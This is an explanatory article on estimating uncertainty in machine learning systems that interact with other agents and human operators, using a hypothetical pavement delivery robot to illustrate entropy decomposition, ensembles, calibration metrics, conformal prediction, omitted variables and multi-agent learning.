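# Estimating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Systems That Work with Other Agents and People

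## Uncertainty estimates and the assumptions behind them

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how far a model's output may be wrong. Its methods attach a number, a probability distribution or a set of possible outcomes to each prediction or action. A weather model can give a range for tomorrow's temperature instead of a single figure, and a medical classifier can give a chance of disease instead of just a label. Rudner and Toner (2024) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that this matters because a doctor would probably order different tests for a patient whose eye scan indicates a 0.1% chance of disease than for one whose scan indicates 30%, although a classifier would label neither scan as diseased.

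Most of these methods suit a model that works alone, where inputs resemble the training data and predictions don't affect what happens next. Many systems now work with other agents or people. In multi-agent deployment, other agents (people, vehicles, robots or programs) plan and react in the same environment. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies a typical version, in which one "ego" agent, whose safety is at issue, moves among others that adjust to its behaviour. In human-in-the-loop deployment, a person provides labels, advice or approval, or takes over, while the system is in use.

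A hypothetical robot that delivers parcels along city pavements illustrates both. One model predicts where each nearby pedestrian will be in two seconds, and another gives the probability that the pedestrian will step into the robot's path. The robot uses these outputs to set its speed and its distance from pedestrians. A remote operator watches several such robots over video and can take control of any of them. All figures for the robot below are also hypothetical.

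### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose half the people who stand facing the road at a certain kerb step out and the other half wait. Filming a million more of them would not change the split. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice. It comes from chance or ambiguity and remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. Now suppose someone approaches on a unicycle and the training data contain no unicycles. The model lacks knowledge, and footage of unicyclists would help. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means that more data or inquiry could reduce it.

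The usual way to put figures on the two parts relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is H(p) = −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and suppose that many values of θ are plausible given the training data. For an input x and an outcome y, the decomposition is

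H( E p(y | x, θ) ) = E H( p(y | x, θ) ) + I(y; θ | x)

where E is the average over the plausible values of θ. On the left is the total: average the models' predictions, then take the entropy. The expected entropy E H reverses the order, taking each model's entropy and then the average, and it counts as aleatoric. What is left over is the mutual information I between the outcome and the parameters. It measures how much the plausible models disagree, and it counts as epistemic.

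If two equally plausible models of the pedestrian at the kerb both give a 0.5 chance of stepping out, the total uncertainty is one bit, each model's own entropy is also one bit, and the epistemic term is zero. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits are epistemic. A robot that has only the averaged prediction cannot distinguish these cases, though it should probably respond to them differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems built on large language models, where an ambiguous request is a reason to ask for clarification, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or defer the case to someone else. Similarly, the robot has reason to slow down when the pedestrian really is equally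 likely to step out or stay put, and to call the operator when the models strongly disagree.

The arithmetic is exact, but it is disputed whether the terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether the two should be added. A learner that knows nothing ought to have maximum epistemic uncertainty, and if the total has the same maximum, nothing is left for the aleatoric part, however noisy the task. Mutual information can also be small when models disagree but each is unsure. Two models that give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would favor opposite guesses about the pedestrian, yet the epistemic term is only about 0.03 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators fall to near-random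 performance when the task has non-trivial noise. If this result holds widely, the epistemic estimate is least reliable on busy pavements, where the robot needs it.

The boundary between the two parts also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is chance to most observers but would be partly predictable to anyone who knew the coin's full physical state. Likewise, a robot with a camera that can track where people are looking could predict some of the crossings that a robot with a worse camera must treat as chance.

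More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, itself a fair coin flip, fixes every label in region 1, and the model must predict a label there. By the formula above, the uncertainty is one bit, all of it epistemic, and it stays at one bit however many cases from region 0 are added. A single observation from region 1 removes it. In the robot example, region 0 might be the daytime streets that supplied all the logs, and region 1 the entrance to a night market, where people either walk around robots or stop to look at them. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples from the same source can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.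 Even if one log in 10,000 came from the market, a thousand logs would leave the uncertainty nearly unchanged. The construction is deliberately extreme and does not show how common such cases are, but it does show that uncertainty can persist as logs accumulate without being due to chance.

### Ensembles

A single trained network has only one value of θ, so there is nothing to compare its predictions with. To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points. They average the networks' predictions and use the disagreement between them to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The networks tend to agree on inputs close to the training data and diverge elsewhere. If each network outputs a mean and a variance for, say, a pedestrian's position along the pavement, the average of the variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty and the variance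 of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) survey the alternatives and report that ensembles have done best across several independent benchmarks. They also note that five networks are a common choice, that the computing resources needed grow in proportion to the number of networks, and that the advantage of ensembles narrows once each network is properly calibrated.

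Disagreement is still only an indirect measure of ignorance. Rudner and Toner warn that all the networks may give the same wrong answer, and that nobody can verify for a given input that they have not. For example, five networks trained on the robot's daytime logs will all lack whatever information those logs lack. Young shows mathematically that the spread of the networks' predictions can depend more on the training procedure than on what is unknown. In one training regime, the spread shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In another, where the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, the spread is noise left over from their random starting points, and a training setting determines its scale. Real ensembles probably fall somewhere between these regimes, and an engineer cannot tell where. The benchmark results are a good reason to use an ensemble as a warning signal,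 but they give little reason to assume it is safe to proceed when the networks agree.

### Calibration, sharpness and ranking

Rudner and Toner give two reasons not to read a classifier's raw scores as probabilities, even though the scores lie between zero and one and sum to one. First, training rewards accurate labels more than accurate probabilities. Second, because the scores must sum to one across the available labels, a system that reads handwritten postcodes has to pick a digit even when the image shows an insect.

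A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the observed frequency of events. The raw scores may not have this property. If c is the stated probability of an event and Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, a calibrated forecast satisfies Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that it uses. For example, if the robot's model is calibrated, 80% of the pedestrians to whom it assigns an 80% chance of stepping out do so.

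Engineers commonly use three measures to check a forecast:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Zero is best.
- The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)². Lower is better.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened got a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

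In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, the pedestrian steps out in 200. A constant forecast gives every pedestrian a 0.2 probability of stepping out. A sorting forecast gives 0.8 to 200 pedestrians, of whom 160 step out, and 0.05 to the other 800, of whom 40 step out. A halved forecast uses the same two groups but gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.025.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
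|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.2 for everyone) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Sorting (0.8 or 0.05) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 |
| Halved (0.4 or 0.025) | 0.10 | 0.103 | 0.875 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless, because a robot that relied on it would brake for everyone or for no one. ECE is zero for both this forecast and the sorting forecast, so it cannot distinguish them. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not detect miscalibration. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the robot would then treat an 80% risk as 40%. The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. Lin and colleagues explain that, by a decomposition due to Murphy, it equals a reliability term minus a resolution term plus a term fixed by how common the event is. The reliability term is zero under perfect calibration, and the resolution term is larger when the forecast distinguishes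 cases better. The sorting forecast scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.07, while the constant forecast, which has zero resolution, scores 0.16.

ECE also depends on the number of bins and how the analyst draws them, and Lin and colleagues note that these choices can change which of two methods scores better. An ECE reported without its binning is therefore hard to interpret.

More importantly for a robot on the street, each of these figures describes only the cases used to produce it. Distribution shift is a change between those cases and the ones a system encounters later. Rudner and Toner give the example of a car trained in San Francisco that encounters snow when it is sent to Boston in winter. Engineers can often repair calibration on familiar data with little effort. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out cases. But Gillis and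 Trappenberg stress that this repair does not help the model detect unfamiliar inputs, and that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how the model will behave under shift.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to build a prediction set that contains the truth at a rate the user chooses. It does not require the model's own confidence to be accurate. The share of cases in which the set contains the truth is called its coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the split version, which is the simplest and most commonly used. For the robot, with a target of 90%, it works as follows.

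1. Fit the position model on one set of logged encounters, then freeze it.
2. Take 99 other encounters, the calibration set. In each, measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position of the pedestrian.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Compute the rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of errors, α is the tolerated failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Take the 90th smallest error, say 0.8 metres.
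5. For each new pedestrian, draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around the predicted position.

The circle contains the pedestrian's actual position with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any model and any sample size, but a bad model produces large errors and therefore a large circle. With fewer than nine calibration errors, the computed rank exceeds the number of errors available, so the radius becomes infinite and the circle provides no information.

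The score can be distance or any other function that gives larger values to outcomes that fit the model's predictions less well. The prediction set consists of every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. For a classifier, the set is a list of labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score still yields valid sets but may make them too large to be useful. Plain distance gives the same radius on an empty pavement as outside a school.

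A robot also predicts many times during one encounter, and successive errors resemble each other. Binny and Dixit handle this by keeping only the largest error from each recorded run at each prediction horizon. Ninety-nine runs then give 99 scores per horizon, and the 90% refers to whole runs, not moments within them. The guarantee therefore depends on what counts as one case. If the robot's engineers score single encounters, the 90% guarantee does not cover a whole delivery route with twenty encounters.

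### Exchangeability

The guarantee rests on one assumption, that the data are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next.

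The proof ranks the new pedestrian's error among the 99 old ones. If all 100 errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the sorted order, so it has a 90/100 probability of being among the first 90. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, but it assumes nothing about the model or the shape of the distribution. If the calibration errors date from July and the new one from an icy morning in January, the new error will tend to be larger than most of the others. If it always exceeded them all, coverage would be zero while the nominal figure remained 90%. For the same reason, the calibration encounters must not be used to fit the model, because errors on cases used for fitting would be smaller than errors on new ones.

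Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over calibration sets, and an engineer usually has just one. Binny and Dixit use a version of the guarantee that accounts for this. With 99 independent errors and a 90% target, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. An unlucky set could well leave the robot with 86% coverage. More calibration data narrows the spread.

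The 90% is also an average over situations, and collecting more data does not change that. Suppose nine encounters in ten are on open pavement, where the circle covers 95% of pedestrians, and one in ten is at a school gate, where it covers 45%. Overall coverage is exactly 90%. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, as opposed to conditional coverage, which must hold for every kind of input separately. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports the finding that conditional coverage is impossible to guarantee for an arbitrary continuous distribution. The engineers can measure coverage at the school gate separately if they think of it beforehand, but they cannot do this for every situation.

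Rudner and Toner write that it is often impossible to detect when exchangeability has failed, and that the applications in which people most want uncertainty estimates are the ones that break the assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe permutation tests, which formally test exchangeability by comparing a statistic of the data in its actual order with the same statistic after random reordering. The two positions are compatible because a permutation test's power depends on the analyst picking a statistic that responds to the change that actually occurs, and the test needs outcomes, which arrive after the robot has already acted on its predictions.

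### The robot in company

A robot's safety margin can itself change how pedestrians behave. Suppose that engineers gathered the 99 calibration errors while the robot drove with no safety margin. They then install the 0.8-metre circle, and the robot starts to stop earlier and pass wider. Some people walk straight at it because they have found that it gives way, and others hesitate because it has hesitated. Because of the circle, the errors now come from encounters unlike those in the calibration set. Binny and Dixit call this endogenous distribution shift, in contrast to exogenous shift, such as snow, which the system does not cause. Measuring the errors again gives a new radius, which can change people's behaviour again.

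Even if the engineers never change the software, exchangeability can fail because people get used to the robot. Many of the people it meets are the same commuters every morning. Encounters can be dependent and still exchangeable, as the shuffled cards show, but the tenth week's encounters are not exchangeable with the first week's if people have grown used to the robot and behave differently around it. If a second robot from the same company runs the same model, both are likely to misjudge the same pedestrian at the same moment, so the second robot's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

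The operator affects the records from which engineers compute calibration. Suppose the operator takes over in the 100 most awkward of 1,000 encounters. Nobody learns what the pedestrian would have done if the robot had continued. If the engineers exclude those 100 encounters, the calibration figures may be excellent, but they cover only the 900 easier cases. If the engineers include them, the outcomes reflect the operator's driving as well as the robot's predictions.

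The chance of a collision also depends on the operator's attention, the delay on the video link and the number of other robots requesting help at that moment. A model of pedestrians includes none of these. They are omitted sources of uncertainty, which means that they affect the outcome but are neither in the model nor varied in its data. They therefore do not produce high entropy or a wide circle. For example, five networks that predict footsteps will not disagree more when the operator is looking at another screen.

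## Listing the sources of uncertainty a model leaves out

The operator's attention is only one omitted source. Before choosing an estimator, engineers need to find the others by listing everything that could change the outcome. Writing as statisticians, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues argue in *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023) that researchers have concentrated on quantifying uncertainty and paid little attention to its sources, especially defects in the data. The paper defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the recorded inputs and calls all other uncertainty epistemic.

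### A missing variable

Suppose the delivery robot also hands over parcels at a hospital entrance. Staff average 10 seconds per handover, with a standard deviation of 1 second. Visitors, who have never used the robot, average 16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Both groups' times are normally distributed. Scheduling software uses a 95% interval for the handover time to decide when the next robot can approach.

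The engineers collected their data before the service opened to visitors, so the logs contain only handovers to staff. Their interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, or about 8 to 12 seconds. Once visitors make up 30% of recipients, the interval still covers 95% of staff handovers but only about 2% of visitor handovers. Overall coverage is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 67%.

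Gruber and colleagues analyse omitted variables with the law of total variance. Let Y be the outcome, x the recorded inputs and Z a variable that affects the outcome but is not recorded. Then

Var(Y | x) = E[ Var(Y | x, Z) ] + E[ ( E(Y | x, Z) − E(Y | x) )² ]

where the outer averages run over the values of Z. The first term is the average variance within each group of recipients. Here it is 0.7 × 1² + 0.3 × 2² = 1.9. The second term is the variance between the group means. The overall mean is 11.8 seconds, so this term is 0.7 × (10 − 11.8)² + 0.3 × (16 − 11.8)² = 7.56. The total is 9.46, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 seconds, about three times the engineers' estimate. Some 80% of the variance comes from the type of recipient.

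The engineers could add visitors to the data with or without a note of who received each parcel. The table compares the results.

| Data | 95% interval (seconds) | Staff covered | Visitors covered | All covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 8.0 to 12.0 | 95% | 2% | 67% |
| Both, type not recorded | 5.8 to 17.8 | nearly 100% | 82% | 95% |
| Both, type recorded | 8.0 to 12.0 for staff, 12.1 to 19.9 for visitors | 95% | 95% | 95% |

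Without the note, overall coverage looks right, but the interval is much too wide for staff and too narrow for nearly one visitor in five. Gruber and colleagues show that an omitted variable can cause both faults at once. With the note, the interval's average width also falls from 12.1 seconds to 5.1.

A variable can affect uncertainty even if it doesn't affect the average. If visitors also took 10 seconds on average but still varied twice as much as staff, a single interval for everyone would cover 99% of staff handovers and 82% of visitor handovers. Gruber and colleagues point out that training with the usual loss functions would not select such a variable even if it were in the data, because it doesn't improve the prediction. Engineers who keep only variables that improve accuracy will discard it.

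### Why the estimate stays confident

Suppose each of the five networks in an ensemble is trained on its own sample of 1,000 staff handovers. The networks' predicted means would typically be within a few hundredths of a second of 10 seconds, and each would estimate a variance close to 1. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be almost zero, and training on more staff handovers would reduce it further, even though visitors would still take 6 seconds longer than predicted. Split conformal prediction has the same problem, because calibrating on errors from staff handovers produces an interval that is the right size only for staff.

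This argument depends on which information the inputs contain. If the only inputs are the parcel's weight and the time of day, they can be identical for a nurse and a visitor, and any function of those inputs must then give the same estimate for both. If the inputs include a camera image, visitors may look different from uniformed staff, and the networks' estimates may differ on the unfamiliar images. An ensemble can therefore detect an unfamiliar case only if the difference appears in its inputs, and even then detection isn't guaranteed.

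A deployed language model is usually a single set of parameters, and Lin and colleagues explain that this makes the epistemic term in the entropy formula zero by construction. The formula then attributes all the uncertainty to chance, even when the model lacks a fact. Researchers work around this with methods such as training an ensemble of small add-on modules for one base model, but the resulting variants presumably share the base model's gaps.

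Once engineers have listed a source, they can represent it before they have any data on it. For example, they could assume that 10% to 50% of recipients will be visitors, who will take 3 to 10 seconds longer than staff. The interval would then widen before the first visitor arrived. Its width would depend on a guess, but this guess is safer than implicitly assuming there will be no visitors.

### Errors in the records

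Even a variable that is in the data can be measured with error. Suppose 10% of pedestrians who are looking at the robot step out, compared with 70% of those who are not. When the camera software reports that a pedestrian is looking, it is right 80% of the time. The probability of stepping out after such a report is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. By the law of total variance, about a third of the variance in the outcome comes from the software's errors. A model trained on these reports is calibrated as long as the error rate stays the same. If the software is right only 60% of the time at dusk, the true probability rises to 0.34, but the model still gives 0.22. Gruber and colleagues treat an omitted variable as the limiting case, in which the measurement is too noisy to carry any information.

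Errors in the outcomes do a different kind of damage. For an outcome that either happens or does not, Gruber and colleagues show that

P(recorded as yes | x) = P(truly yes | x) + P(false yes | x) − P(false no | x)

Suppose 5% of pedestrians step into the robot's path, and labelers mislabel 10% of the video clips at random, whatever the true answer. False yeses make up 9.5% of all clips and false noes 0.5%, so the recorded rate is 14%, nearly three times the true one. Adding more clips with the same error rate would not remove the bias. A calibration check would not detect it either if the test labels contained the same errors.

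Labellers also differ in systematic ways. Gruber and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Massing and colleagues in which experts assigned occupation codes to survey answers. Experts from different institutes agreed in 57% of cases, while two experts from the same institute agreed in about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained on one institute's codes would partly learn that institute's unwritten rules. When several people label each case, engineers often keep only the majority label, which discards the evidence of disagreement.

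Data collection can remove cases altogether. Suppose the robot's timer gives up after 15 seconds and saves nothing. It would drop about 69% of visitor handovers and almost no staff handovers. Visitors would make up 12% of the records instead of 30%, and the recorded visitors would be the fast ones. In general,

f(y | x, recorded) = [ P(recorded | y, x) / P(recorded | x) ] × f(y | x)

where f is the distribution of the outcome. The records give the right distribution only if the factor in brackets is 1, which means that, for given inputs, the outcome does not affect whether a case enters the records. The timer violates this condition. Survey statisticians look for such problems with the Total Survey Error framework, which traces the errors that can arise at each stage of producing a dataset. Gruber and colleagues recommend the same exercise for other kinds of data.

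### Changes after deployment

Even perfect records describe the conditions in which someone collected them. Gruber and colleagues split the distribution that a model tries to learn into two parts:

f(y | x) = ∫ f(y | x, z) f(z | x) dz

The first part is how the outcome depends on the inputs and the unrecorded variables. The second is how common each value of the unrecorded variables is for given inputs. If both parts stay the same after deployment, so does the distribution. When the hospital service opens to visitors, only the second part changes, because no individual is faster or slower than before. The first part would change if the robot had a stiffer lid, or if recipients learned to use the robot or reacted to its predictions.

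A model can safely leave out a variable if it adds no information about the outcome once the inputs are known and the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Many variables do not meet both conditions. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a product's star rating from the text of a review. Customers may base the rating partly on opinions they did not write down, so a change in those opinions can make the model wrong even if the reviews read the same.

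Engineers could in principle solve the problem by including every variable that affects the outcome, but Gruber and colleagues concede that this has little practical value, because people rarely know all the variables and can measure even fewer. They emphasize expert knowledge instead. For the handover model, the expert may well be the hospital receptionist, who has watched visitors struggle with unfamiliar equipment for years.

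Engineers also need to update the list once the system is running. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 186 studies of systems in which software senses and controls physical equipment. Of the 185 studies it could assign to a stage of the system's life, 91 located uncertainty in operation, 35 in development or testing, and 59 in both. A list made only at the design stage would therefore miss much of the uncertainty these studies describe.

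### People, tools and other agents

In the same survey, 108 studies (58%) traced uncertainty to the environment or to physical processes, such as weather, traffic and friction. Only 44 (24%) traced it to people, through lapses of attention, mistakes, changing preferences or misplaced trust. For example, Sridhar and colleagues studied how a driver's wandering mind affects braking and takeover in a partially automated car. Khan and colleagues also sorted the studies by type of uncertainty instead of by cause. They placed 21 (11%) under human interaction and 17 (9%) under behaviour and decisions, a type that also includes the decisions of autonomous machines.

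These counts measure what researchers wrote about, not how often people cause failures. Khan and colleagues mostly searched software-engineering and industrial-systems publications, and their selected venues include no human-factors journal, so the low share for human sources may partly reflect where they searched. The share is still informative about the engineering literature, which designers of such systems are likely to consult. A single author coded the studies for each question, although the whole team checked the categories.

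Communication between people and machines can also fail when each side is competent on its own. *Characterizing Interaction Uncertainty in Human-Machine Teams* (Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues, 2024) proposes the term "interaction uncertainty" for uncertainty in this two-way communication, drawing on cognitive psychology and multi-agent systems research, among other fields. For example, the delivery robot might send an alert because a pedestrian is hard to predict, and the operator might mistake it for a camera fault. The operator might then press "continue" to dismiss the fault, and the robot would treat this as permission to proceed. This could happen even if the pedestrian forecast were perfectly calibrated. Logs usually contain the messages but not how the recipient understood them, so a model trained on the logs has no examples of the misunderstanding.

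Agents built on language models have further sources of uncertainty because they call software tools and work through many steps. Lin and colleagues list five sources, three of them specific to agents. The list below applies all five to a hypothetical agent that books the hospital's deliveries, and gives the responses Lin and colleagues suggest for those three.

- Ambiguity in the task (aleatoric). The request is to take a parcel to Dr Patel, and the hospital has two doctors of that name.
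- Missing knowledge (epistemic). A ward has moved since the model's training.
- Tools and the environment. The staff directory returns an old entry, or two entries that conflict. The agent can repeat the query or check another source.
- Accumulation over steps. The agent misreads the ward number at the start, and every later step relies on it. The agent can return to an earlier step or make a new plan.
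- Other agents. A second agent confirms the wrong ward because both agents learned from similar data. The system can weight each claim by its reliability and keep any dissenting view.

An agent that accepts another agent's confident claim also takes on the uncertainty behind it, often without any record of where the claim came from.

### Does the two-way split still help?

Two studies give evidence that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful. Gruber and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who studied how to choose which examples to pay people to label. Choosing those with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by entropy. Lin and colleagues cite Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), who trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activations. The classifiers could distinguish inherently unanswerable questions from those a larger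 model could answer.

The handover example shows why the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is nevertheless disputed. If the model has no input for the type of recipient, all 9.46 units of variance count as aleatoric. If it has one, an average of 1.9 units count as aleatoric, and Gruber and colleagues would call the other 7.56 epistemic. As with the robot whose camera can track where people look, the boundary depends on what the engineers record, which they can still decide at the design stage.

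What counts as aleatoric can also change while a system is in use. Lin and colleagues note that noise in a tool's reply is aleatoric from the agent's current position, but the agent may be able to reduce it by asking again. The robot could likewise ask recipients whether they have used it before. If the answer always revealed the type of recipient, the average variance would fall from 9.46 to 1.9. If the answer were right 90% of the time for both groups, the variance would fall only to about 4.9. Asking twice would help if the robot had misheard the first answer, but not if the recipient had misunderstood the question.

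Researchers disagree about what should follow from this. Gruber and colleagues conclude that a simple split does not adequately describe the many sources of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues keep the two classical categories and add three. They also report an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) that even two numbers may be too few to describe an agent's uncertainty. Papamarkou and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing that every component of an agent report a full probability distribution and that the system combine these distributions by the rules of probability. Lin and colleagues treat this as a position rather than an established result because none of the agent systems in the papers they collected implements it.

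The split still seems useful for choosing a response, as long as engineers specify the variables and actions they mean. For example, they can use logged answers to test the claim that asking who the recipient is would remove up to 80% of the variance. They cannot tell from the word "epistemic" alone what to ask or how much the answer would help.

### The inventory

An inventory should therefore record each uncertainty's type and what could reduce it. In *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning*, Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello (2022) provide questions that help fill it in. They study hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, in which software breaks a large task into actions that a machine or a person can carry out. The time, money or energy each action uses may be uncertain. For each source of uncertainty, they ask whether a machine, a person or either one carries out the action, whether the cause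 lies inside that agent or in its surroundings, and whether it is regular or random.

Regular sources of uncertainty, such as visiting hours and battery wear, follow some pattern. Engineers can estimate their distribution from records, or state a belief about it if there are no records. Random sources are rare and follow no pattern, and Alnazer and colleagues hold that planners cannot model them in advance.

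The table applies these ideas to the delivery robot.

| Source | Who or what varies | Do the data vary it? | Which estimator could see it? | What to do if none can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's experience | Staff or visitor | No, the logs cover staff only | An ensemble, if the camera image shows a difference | Record the type, collect visitor handovers, and allow extra time until then |
| Misread gaze | Camera software | In daylight, but not at dusk | A calibrated forecast in daylight | Compare the software with hand-checked images at dusk, and slow down after dark |
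| Labelling errors | People who label video | Only if several people label the same clip | A model of each labeller's errors | Have experts relabel a sample, and keep every vote |
| Lost handovers | Timer | No, it saves nothing after 15 seconds | None | Log each one as "longer than 15 seconds" |
| Operator's attention | Operator's workload and fatigue | No, the logs omit response times | None | Log response times, and make sure the robot can stop without help |
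| Misunderstood alert | Robot's message and operator's reading of it | No, the logs contain only the messages | None | Test the alerts with operators, and require a specific reply |
| Second robot's agreement | Shared model and training data | No, both robots have the same gaps | None that compares only these two robots | Use a different sensor or an independently trained model |
| Outdated directory entry | Hospital's records | Sometimes | Repeated queries, if the fault is intermittent | Check the entry with the ward |
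| Reaction to a new safety margin | Pedestrians | No, the logs predate the margin | None before release | Run a small trial with the new margin |
| Fire alarm | Building | No | None | Stop, clear the exit and call the operator |

Engineers should fill in the third column from the logs, because a team may remember testing at dusk even if the logs contain only a few minutes of it. If the fourth column is marked "none", a better estimator will not help, and the team has to change the data, the procedure or the robot. The fire alarm is on the list only because someone thought of it, and other rare events will be missing. The robot needs a response to these events that does not depend on identifying the cause, such as calling the operator whenever a handover lasts longer than 30 seconds.

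## Estimating uncertainty about unfamiliar or learning partners

Some entries in such an inventory are other agents, which make their own decisions and may change how they make them. Suppose the delivery robot regularly meets a floor-cleaning machine in a hospital corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. The robot can wait or advance. If it advances and the machine backs into an alcove, the robot saves 20 seconds compared with waiting. If the machine stays put, the robot has to reverse and loses 5 seconds. If the machine backs up with probability q, advancing saves 20q − 5(1 − q) = 25q − 5 seconds on average, so it saves time on average only if q is above 0.2.

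The robot could use reinforcement learning to learn when to advance. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its actions) to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on the policies of the others.

### Why the environment seems to change

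From the robot's point of view, the machine is part of the corridor. Let s be the current situation, a the robot's action and b the machine's action. The probability that the robot faces situation s′ next is

P_robot(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where π is the machine's policy and P describes how the corridor responds to both actions. Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the left-hand side stays fixed. If the machine is also learning, π changes, and so does the left-hand side. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens even when the environment itself has not changed. Researchers then call the environment non-stationary.

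For example, the machine might yield 80% of the time in March, when advancing saves the robot 15 seconds on average. Because the robot reverses when the machine refuses to yield, the machine learns to refuse more often, and by May it yields only 30% of the time. Advancing now saves only 2.5 seconds on average, so the March data are misleading. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that such changes are harder to approximate than random noise because they come from another agent's structured learning.

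*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts algorithms into five groups by how they handle this problem. Some ignore it, some discard old data, some prepare for a particular kind of opponent, some learn a model of the opponent, and some also model what the opponent believes about them. Discarding old data is simple, but the robot loses what it knows about the corridor as well as the machine.

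### What a value ensemble measures

A value function estimates the total future reward an agent can expect after taking an action in a given situation. Engineers often train an ensemble of value functions. In work on single agents, such as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), they usually interpret disagreement between the members as epistemic uncertainty. This interpretation can fail in two ways when the agent has partners.

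First, an unpredictable partner increases disagreement among the value functions. Suppose five value functions each learn from a separate sample of 100 encounters. If the partner always yields, all five estimate that advancing saves 20 seconds. If it yields half the time, their estimates typically vary by about 1.25 seconds around the true value, even though each still learns from 100 encounters. A partner that keeps changing adds further variation.

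*Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect. In its example, two agents must lift a heavy object together. The reward for lifting depends on whether the other agent lifts too, so the value estimates continue to differ until the agents consistently succeed or fail. The method directs agents towards actions with a high average value and large differences between the estimates, because these actions probably need cooperation. With five value functions per agent, it improved three existing algorithms by 60%, 47% and 539%, averaged over 21 tasks.

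Danino and Shimkin (2025), in *Ensemble-MIX*, treat much of the same disagreement as a nuisance. When they made agents' actions more random in a predator-prey game, the variance across the ensemble rose by 44%. They propose using kurtosis instead, which responds mainly to a few members with extreme estimates and rose by only 3.9%. In a comparison on four tasks, agents that explored where variance was high did worse than agents that didn't use the ensemble to explore, and agents that used kurtosis did best. Kurtosis needs a larger ensemble, however. With only five members, the score on one combat task fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The two papers agree that disagreement partly reflects the behaviour of other agents, and an engineer can't determine from either signal whether the robot should study the corridor or the machine.

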